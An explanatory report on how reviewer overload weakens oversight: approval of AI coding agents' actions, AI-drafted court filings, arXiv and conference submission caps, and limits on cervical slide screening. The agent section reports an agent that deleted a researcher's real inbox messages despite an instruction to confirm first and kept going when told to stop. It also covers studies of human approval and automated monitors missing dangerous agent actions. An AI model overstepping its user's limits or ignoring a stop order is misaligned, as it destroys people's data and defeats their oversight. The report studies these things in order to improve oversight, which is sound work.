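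An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and repeats. The software carries out each action, so it can also wait for the user's approval first.

Products differ in which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for approval when it needs to leave, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. With both products, as in code review, approving takes the least effort.

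One task can involve dozens of commands, and some people run several agents at once. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that as approval requests pile up, users stop inspecting them carefully, and that switching between parallel agents makes this worse.

The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both).

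### What the usage figures show

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off requests for certain commands.

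People can have a high approval rate even when they check every request carefully. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets through nearly all the harmful requests. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from inside the company.

Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic argues from this difference that users click through requests out of habit. The plan rejections show that users are willing to object, but people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates could differ even if users read every request.

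Experience also changes how people supervise agents. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching Claude work and interrupting it.

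More modest readings are possible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that some of the shift may come from users changing a default they never wanted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. An agent that no longer stops to ask also gives its user more occasions to interrupt.

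Interrupting an agent works well when it is heading in the wrong direction, but may come too late to prevent an irreversible action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

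Developers' own accounts suggest that many approval requests get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who had not (43%), perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that a company cannot assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully.

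### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model:

1. Guard software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the guard refers the rest to a person.
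3. The person judges every request correctly up to a fixed capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further request.
4. A dangerous action gets through if the guard scores it too low or if the tired person approves it.

The person's reliability at the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − k))

where k is the capacity, counted in requests. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

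Lowering the threshold makes the guard refer more actions to the person, so fewer dangerous ones bypass review. But the added reviews also make the person less reliable on later ones. As the threshold drops, the share of dangerous actions that get through therefore first falls and then rises.

| Capacity (requests) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard refers everything |
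|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result depends on the reviewer getting tired and on the guard telling risky actions from safe ones better than chance. If the reviewer stayed equally reliable throughout, referring every action would catch the largest number of dangerous actions. With a guard that chose at random, referring more actions would still catch more of the dangerous actions on average, because even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one in five.

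Turan assumed the fatigue curve and studied no human reviewers. The modelled reviewer never recovers by taking a break. The test set contained only 125 actions, which Turan labelled alone and chose to favour hard cases. Two thirds of them counted as dangerous, surely far more than in ordinary use. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions as three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Turan therefore defends the shape of the curve but not the percentages.

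### Experiments with people

Anthropic ran the closest test of the fatigue assumption in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

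The testers did get worse, as Turan assumed reviewers would. But Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, and these testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, compared with about 86% overall. Most of the misses therefore had little to do with the length of the session.

The testers had little to lose in projects that were not their own, so developers protecting their own files may do better. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the catch rate is so low that these objections probably don't fully explain it.

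Yan's experiment tested whether people catch more of an AI assistant's improper actions when they receive fewer approval requests. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven improper ones. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven improper ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

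The second group did no better than the first, although it had far fewer requests to judge and 70% of them were improper, compared with 39% for the first group. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting. Its members mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the improper actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of improper actions.

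The experiment does not refute Turan, because eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person may welcome a $12 travel insurance policy they never asked for. But the experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests achieves little if people were not already overloaded.

Better information seems to help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks fine unless the user knows that the agent copied raw invoice data into the file several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

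| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last format may be no better than the log, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best format, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

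The fuller formats also took at least twice as long to review as the short descriptions. A person with 300 requests a day would need about 80 minutes for the short descriptions and 165 minutes for the last format. In the condition V × L ≤ C, fuller formats raise L, the time each request takes to review, so they are practical only if V, the number of requests, falls.

### The responsibility vacuum

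*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that the problem would remain even if no reviewer were tired or careless. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

They restate the condition V × L ≤ C as G ≤ H, where G is the rate at which decisions need approval and H, equal to C divided by L, is the rate at which a person can properly verify them. While the condition holds, the person who approves a decision can understand it and answer for it. They argue that once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, understanding no longer affects the outcome and review becomes nominal.

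The approval records look the same either way. If something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the automated tests that passed, but those tests may rest on the agent's own report that it had finished. Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated tests can make this worse. Test results are quicker to read than the code, so a busy reviewer reads them instead.

They offer no data, and the sudden threshold is the least convincing part. Reviewers at the company that doubled its code output seem to have kept doing a fixed amount of detailed review rather than stopping altogether.

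The argument about responsibility is stronger because it holds even if automated checks catch more dangerous actions than people do. The person who approved the 200th request of the day is still the one on record as responsible for it. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of single decisions, or openly let the system act on its own and hold the organisation liable.

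### Would fewer, better-chosen requests restore real review?

Developers can reduce the number of approval requests because they choose which actions need approval. A sandbox can let harmless actions run without a request, and software can screen the rest. Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. OpenAI says that combining a sandbox with an automated reviewer makes Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

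In Anthropic's early tests, its software for screening agents' actions wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. If an agent took 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, software with those error rates would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and four harmless ones, so a person would get about 12 requests instead of 1,000.

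If that person still caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about one of the ten, no more than if they reviewed all 1,000. If reviewing so few requests raised the rate to 80%, they would stop between six and seven. The reply therefore depends on whether people use the extra time to look more closely. Yan's results are discouraging, but those of Hossain and colleagues suggest that sending fewer requests could work if each one also explained the consequences.

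Anthropic's "auto mode" goes further by taking the person out of most of these decisions. The software blocks risky actions itself, and the agent then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment, the software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding their judgement would have raised that share by about half a percentage point. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

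For the actions that software approves, this is close to the third of Romanchuk and Bondar's options. It may well be safer than having a tired person click to approve them, but it does not restore human review.

Using past approvals to decide when an agent should ask for permission carries another risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired, rather than because they have a settled preference. A system that treats every approval as a preference could stop asking about actions that its user approved while too tired to read the requests.

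People who rarely have to step in may also get worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation erodes the skills and awareness that oversight needs. They recommend adding pauses at important moments, rotating the people who oversee agents, and training them to recognise fatigue.

Clearer displays can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new interface helped 12 people find an agent's errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects in an agent's code.

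An organisation therefore cannot tell from its reviewers' confidence whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the same checks that could expose nominal review at an insurer: review times, refusal rates and seeded errors. If people approve the seeded errors, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. The organisation could also use seeded errors to test whether people review better when they get fewer requests, by randomly giving some reviewers ten well-explained requests a day and others a hundred.

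## Courts, archives and conferences facing AI-written submissions

A company that runs AI agents can decide how many to run and which of their actions need approval. Courts, research archives and conferences have less control over their workload, because almost anyone can submit work to them. Naito contrasts them with a hospital whose own staff use AI to help diagnose patients. The hospital controls its caseload, so better tools and training may be enough for it to keep up.

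Until recently, the effort of writing kept submissions down, though nobody designed it to. Someone who sues in a US federal court without a lawyer must show that the court has jurisdiction, set out enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and follow rules that vary by type of case. A research paper could take months. This effort also deterred people with good claims.

AI greatly reduces the work of drafting, but judges and referees still have to read the result. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the early example of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which received about five times its usual number of stories in February 2023 and temporarily closed to submissions. Federal courts cannot close to new cases like that, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

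### More people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, but in fiscal year 2025 the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while cases with lawyers on both sides grew only slightly. Plaintiffs without lawyers accounted for nearly all the growth, which was concentrated in cases where drafting is much of the work, such as civil rights complaints and consumer credit disputes, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases.

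Each case also generated more activity. By spring 2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. For cases with lawyers on both sides, the count rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court from people without lawyers was 158% above its earlier average. In the condition V × L ≤ C, V has clearly grown and L may have grown too, while C has hardly changed. Federal judges cannot make up the difference by drafting opinions with AI, because current guidance forbids it.

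Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often flag human writing, especially by non-native English speakers, and miss paraphrased AI text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection for this sample, although the sample contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. If the detector missed AI text, the true share would be higher than the measured one.

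AI drafting probably doesn't explain the whole increase. In fiscal year 2023, people without lawyers were already involved in about 4,200 more cases than average. If AI had helped write the complaints in 1% of the roughly 240,000 cases filed that year, that would be only 2,400 cases. By 2025, a 10.5% share would be about 26,000 cases, more than the 18,280 additional ones. People may also have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown cause and effect, because AI became available to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group.

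### The Stanford study of state courts

State courts handle over 90% of American civil cases. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published a study of complaints in four of these courts, including California's Santa Clara and San Francisco county courts. AI detectors struggle with legal writing because people also write it in standard phrases. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

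To get filings they knew involved AI, the researchers used a database of cases, collected by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, in which judges caught people citing precedents that do not exist. They combined these filings with comparison filings to make a test set called PhantomDocket. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled the known AI filings more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

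The share of lawsuits drafted with AI in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives the same figure for San Francisco, which excludes debt collection cases. AI drafting was especially common among people without lawyers.

Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. That seems plausible, since careful AI users may produce filings that look less like those in Charlotin's database. But the estimates could also be too high. If many of the known AI filings came from people without lawyers, the method could partly be detecting their writing style rather than AI use, though well-chosen comparison filings should limit this.

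The study measured how people wrote their complaints but did not examine why they sued. If people who would have sued anyway now use a chatbot, a third of complaints could show signs of AI without any extra lawsuits. Stanford HAI acknowledges in its full headline that proving a flood is "another matter".

Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in state courts nationwide rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, and that court administrators did not know whether AI was responsible. AI is unlikely to have been the main cause, since cases rose by about 11% in a year when Shah and Levy found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints.

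### Judges' warnings and orders against individual filers

In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal warned that busy courts can "drown in a flood of filings" produced with AI. They were criticising a family lawyer for a motion they found frivolous and late. The lawyer denied using AI to write court filings, according to *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026).

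Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, describes an October 2026 ruling in which Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that some judges and tribunal members say AI has added significantly to their work. A Vancouver lawyer pointed out that the courts there already had too few judges to hear every application, for reasons beyond AI.

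Some courts have restricted individual filers. In November 2026 the same Florida court told the clerk to reject anything more from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signs it (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). He had filed more than 70 documents in a lower court since April 2025, many of them allegedly written with AI. The order leaves the first check to a lawyer who could be disciplined for signing nonsense, and it takes almost none of the judges' time. But it came only after he had filed those documents, and a similar order could shut out someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

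Courts also fine people for invented citations. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalised people for AI-generated errors, about 800 of them in the United States. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed. One Oregon lawyer had to pay $109,700.

### Invented precedents in a Georgia court order

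In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on nonexistent precedents. They came from a draft that one side's lawyer had written for the judge. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025).

Judges with heavy caseloads often ask lawyers to draft orders, and signing the draft unchanged takes the least effort. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, told Ars Technica that he expects more such cases, including some in criminal courts (*It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). One example doesn't show how common this is, and this one came to light only because the other spouse appealed.

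### Has the quality of rulings fallen?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI-drafted filings have made courts' rulings less accurate. Shah and Levy come closest, and they found little change in how cases end. The share of cases without lawyers that finished within 180 days stayed in its usual range. Among those that finished, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and 23% settled, up from 20%.

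These figures are reassuring about delay but not about accuracy, because a judge who reads every page and one who skims could both dismiss 63% of cases. As with the Board of Immigration Appeals' faster output, the data cannot show whether judges became more efficient or less careful.

Huang's study of the appeals courts suggests a way to find out. Researchers could look at patent or securities cases, which the surge barely affected, and compare courts where other cases surged with courts where they did not. This would be harder than it was for the 2002 surge, because the current one is nearly everywhere. In all but six states, people without lawyers were involved in more federal cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Researchers would therefore have to compare courts with larger and smaller increases.

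### The case for AI drafting

Americans have had a legal right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, but those who do usually fare worse than people with lawyers, even in similar cases. AI gives them some of the help that used to require paying a lawyer. It may also help judges. Judge Braswell, interviewed in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), and many of her colleagues find these cases easier to rule on when people have used AI. If a clear AI draft replaces a confusing homemade one, L falls.

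Shah and Levy's results partly support this. The new cases ended much as the old ones did, although easier drafting might have been expected to attract weak claims. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. At least some of those 500 extra settlements must have gone to people with reasonable claims who would previously have stayed out of court.

The burden on the courts was considerable, however. Dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, so judges dismissed about five more cases for every two that settled. People without lawyers still won outright less than 1% of the time. The figures also leave out slower cases, and a settlement does not prove that a claim was good, since a defendant may pay to avoid legal fees. Still, a court that discouraged AI drafting altogether would probably turn away many people with good claims along with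 those whose claims are frivolous.

### More papers and AI-written reviews

Submissions have grown faster at research archives and conferences than in the courts. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

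Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that submissions meet a basic standard. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. Some of the additional papers are thin, and others split one study into several papers.

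But some of the additional submissions are good. The computer scientist Uriel Feige observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI is more often producing, almost entirely by itself, papers good enough for a major conference in theoretical computer science. Reviewers cannot reject these at a glance, so each one may take more of their time than an obviously bad paper.

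At conferences, other researchers review the papers, usually unpaid, and some have passed the job to AI. Naito cites an estimate by Pangram that AI wrote all of the text in 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. Pangram used its own detector, so the estimate shares the weaknesses of such tools. A reviewer who submits an AI-written review may still have read the paper, so some of these reviews may have involved real human scrutiny.

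### Invented references that passed peer review

AI tools sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references match no database entry because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate from before AI writing tools spread. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references entered three preprint archives and one large collection of journal articles in 2025.

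Moderators at arXiv let through 78.8% of the invented references that authors submitted. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Such audits can go badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced, then withdrew the figure because the software had garbled references when extracting them from PDFs. Zhao and colleagues' subtraction should remove such errors if they were about as common before AI as after it.

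Smaller studies have similar findings. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed each case by hand, found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. Naito cites another study in which about one in twenty papers at two major computing conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were likely invented.

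An invented reference resembles an error planted to test reviewers, because it is plainly wrong and takes a minute or two to check. By that test, journals caught at most about 15% of them, and fewer if authors removed some themselves. This is weak evidence that peer review has become worse, because referees rarely consider it their job to look up every reference, and before AI there were almost no invented ones to miss. But it does show that journals cannot rely on ordinary review to catch a new kind of error. Software could do much of this checking, provided a person confirmed each apparent invention before a journal acted on it.

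### Limits on submissions per person

Four institutions have responded by limiting how much each person may submit.

| Institution | Limit | Whose allowance a submission uses | Submissions since the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 6 applications a year | Each principal investigator | – |
| arXiv | 2 papers a month, 3 in progress at once | The person who submits | 42,152 in October 2026, up from 40,363 in September |
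| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | Each author | 1,665, up from about 800 |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, or 1 for new authors | Each author | – |

In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began limiting each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications a year. In the notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the agency said that one investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. It also said that relatively few investigators submit more than six a year, so the limit probably reduces the total only slightly. The limit's main use is to stop one person from taking up a large share of the reviewers' time.

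arXiv's limit began on October 1, 2026, and covers every subject. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific people, but at their own discretion. The archive had also tried several other measures, which Gault lists. It stopped accepting most review and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January 2026, and announced one-year bans for careless AI-written papers in May. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while the archive improves its tools.

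STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, also requires a video in which an author explains the paper, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). This restores some of the effort that AI removed. ICLR's *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* defines new authors as people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

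### Why a limit per person need not limit the total

A limit per person restricts the total only if the number of people is fixed and many of them are already close to the limit. At STOC, a paper uses up part of every author's allowance. If N people submit, and the average paper has k authors, the number of papers V can be as high as

V = 5N / k

Suppose 2,000 people used to write 800 papers with three authors each, or 1.2 papers per person. (The numbers of people and authors are invented.) Under the limit, the same 2,000 people could submit about 3,300 papers, four times as many. If AI also attracts people who had never submitted to STOC, the maximum rises further. So submissions could have jumped to 1,665 even if everyone obeyed the limit. Unless STOC doubled its pool of reviewers or AI sped up their work, each paper will get about half as much of their time.

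arXiv's first month under its limit looks similar. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports the October figure of 42,152, a record. Even if every submitter used the full allowance, that would take only about 21,000 people. The limit is also easy to share out. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns.

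One month is too short to tell whether arXiv's limit is failing. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month on average, and at that rate would have reached about 41,500 in October without the limit. The actual figure was slightly higher, but monthly numbers fluctuate. The total is also a poor test because arXiv introduced the limit mainly to share moderators' time more fairly. Better tests would be whether good papers now wait less and whether the most prolific submitters take up less of the moderators' time.

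Zhao and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much a limit of two submissions a month can achieve. Invented references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which some, but no more than a tenth, of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points. The share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. This does not contradict Dietterich, because one person could submit dozens of papers with a couple of invented references in each. But if most of the errors come from people who submit one paper at a time, the limit will not prevent them.

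### Complaints of unfairness

These limits treat a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone who generates three bad ones in an afternoon. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there was an explanation for their output, and Gooding (2026) notes a debate over whether arXiv should have applied the limit to everyone. The limit is stricter for people who work alone than for members of a big team, who can take turns submitting.

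A paper that arXiv rejects still counts towards the author's limit of two submissions a month, 闻乐 reports. The rule makes sense because moderators spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it, and without the rule people could keep submitting until something got through. But an author whose paper is wrongly rejected by a tired moderator loses half of that month's allowance.

ICLR's limit of one paper for newcomers is the most open to objection. Some evidence supports it. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on similar papers without them. But most newcomers presumably check their references, and a student with two good papers has to hold one back while an established researcher may submit twenty. ICLR acknowledges that people feel strongly on both sides. Feige would instead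 sort submissions into separate tracks, which might avoid penalising inexperience, but someone would still have to read the submissions.

Courts have less freedom to adopt such limits. A researcher who has used up arXiv's monthly allowance can wait or post the paper elsewhere. But someone who has to wait to sue may miss a legal deadline and lose the claim permanently. This is a strong reason for courts to restrict only people who have already abused the process.

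## The legal limit on how many cervical smear slides one person may screen

arXiv and STOC limit how much people may submit. For cervical smears, US regulators instead limit how much one reviewer may check, and they have enforced that limit since 1992.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A screener, called a cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become cancerous. If the screener finds any, a pathologist also examines the slide. If not, the laboratory usually reports the slide as negative without a second person checking it, so calling a slide negative takes the least effort. At a large Texas laboratory studied in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 73% of cases were read by only one person. Only about one case in 200 there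 had a suspected high-grade change (the kind most likely to become cancer) or worse, so screeners also face the difficulty of spotting rare problems.

### Laboratories that paid by the slide

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) recounts that some paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Witnesses told a Senate hearing that as many as 20% to 40% of results were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In 1989 a California laboratory that had processed about 2,600 Pap tests a day shut after federal authorities found errors, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lab Shut for Misdiagnoses Also Served Out-of-State Clients*.

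By then, Congress had passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Three professional societies opposed the law, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). Specialists had argued that none of the laboratories behind the errors was accredited, which suggests that compulsory accreditation alone might have dealt with the worst of them.

### A ceiling of 100 slides

The law, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), told the health secretary to set a maximum number of slides per person but did not choose the number. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a national committee on the subject, told Paxton that officials settled on the figures "without any scientific backing". The current regulation, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, has these main requirements:

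- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where they work.
- Those 100 slides must take at least eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50.
- A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based on accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.
- A senior colleague re-screens at least 10% of the cases each laboratory's screeners call negative, before the results go out.
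- When a patient has a high-grade change or cancer, the laboratory re-examines any negative slides it still holds from the previous five years.

The maximum pace is 4.8 minutes per slide. The regulation also specifies that the 100-slide limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A screener who needs eight minutes per slide should have a personal limit of 60.

Supervisors seem to rarely set a screener's personal limit below the legal maximum. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners were allowed to screen the legal maximum. Yet screeners differ in accuracy. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, individuals at one laboratory caught between 64% and 100% of abnormal slides. Chance explains some of that spread, since the smallest caseload was 281 slides, which would contain only about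 nine abnormal ones.

### Machines that choose what to view

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks 22 small areas, or fields of view. If all 22 look normal, the screener can call the slide negative. If anything looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, followed about five years later. It picks ten fields. The FDA allowed each screener up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint.

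Nobody in the manufacturers' trials had worked at those speeds for a full day. Tarik Elsheikh, a pathologist who led a professional task force on the limits, examined the trials in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012). The fastest ThinPrep screener was reported to average 230 slides a day, but screened for only 4.2 hours a day and so read about 121. The manufacturer had scaled the number up to eight hours, which assumed that people do not tire. The trials also left out most of the time that screeners spend checking patients' histories and recording results. Elsheikh calculated that, with this work included, screening 200 slides a day would leave 53 seconds per slide to view the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

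### The half-slide rule

Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener first viewed through the machine and then examined in full. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter:

- A slide on which the screener views only the selected fields counts as half.
- A slide examined in full without the machine counts as one.
- A slide that gets both counts as one and a half.

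The total may not exceed 100. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener reads 35 slides by hand, views only the fields on 60, and does both on 20. These 115 slides count as 95 (35 + 30 + 30).

If a share m of machine-assisted slides needs a full examination, the average slide counts as

0.5(1 − m) + 1.5m = 0.5 + m

and the most slides a person may read in eight hours is 100 / (0.5 + m).

| Share examined in full | Most slides in eight hours |
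|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 3% | 189 |
| 20% | 143 |
| 50% | 100 |

The rule is stricter than a flat limit of 200, but it gives screeners close to the limit, and employers who want more slides read, a reason to prefer fewer full examinations. Each full examination uses up as much extra allowance as two slides on which the screener views only the fields. Time pressure creates the same incentive under any counting rule.

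### Does detection fall at higher speeds?

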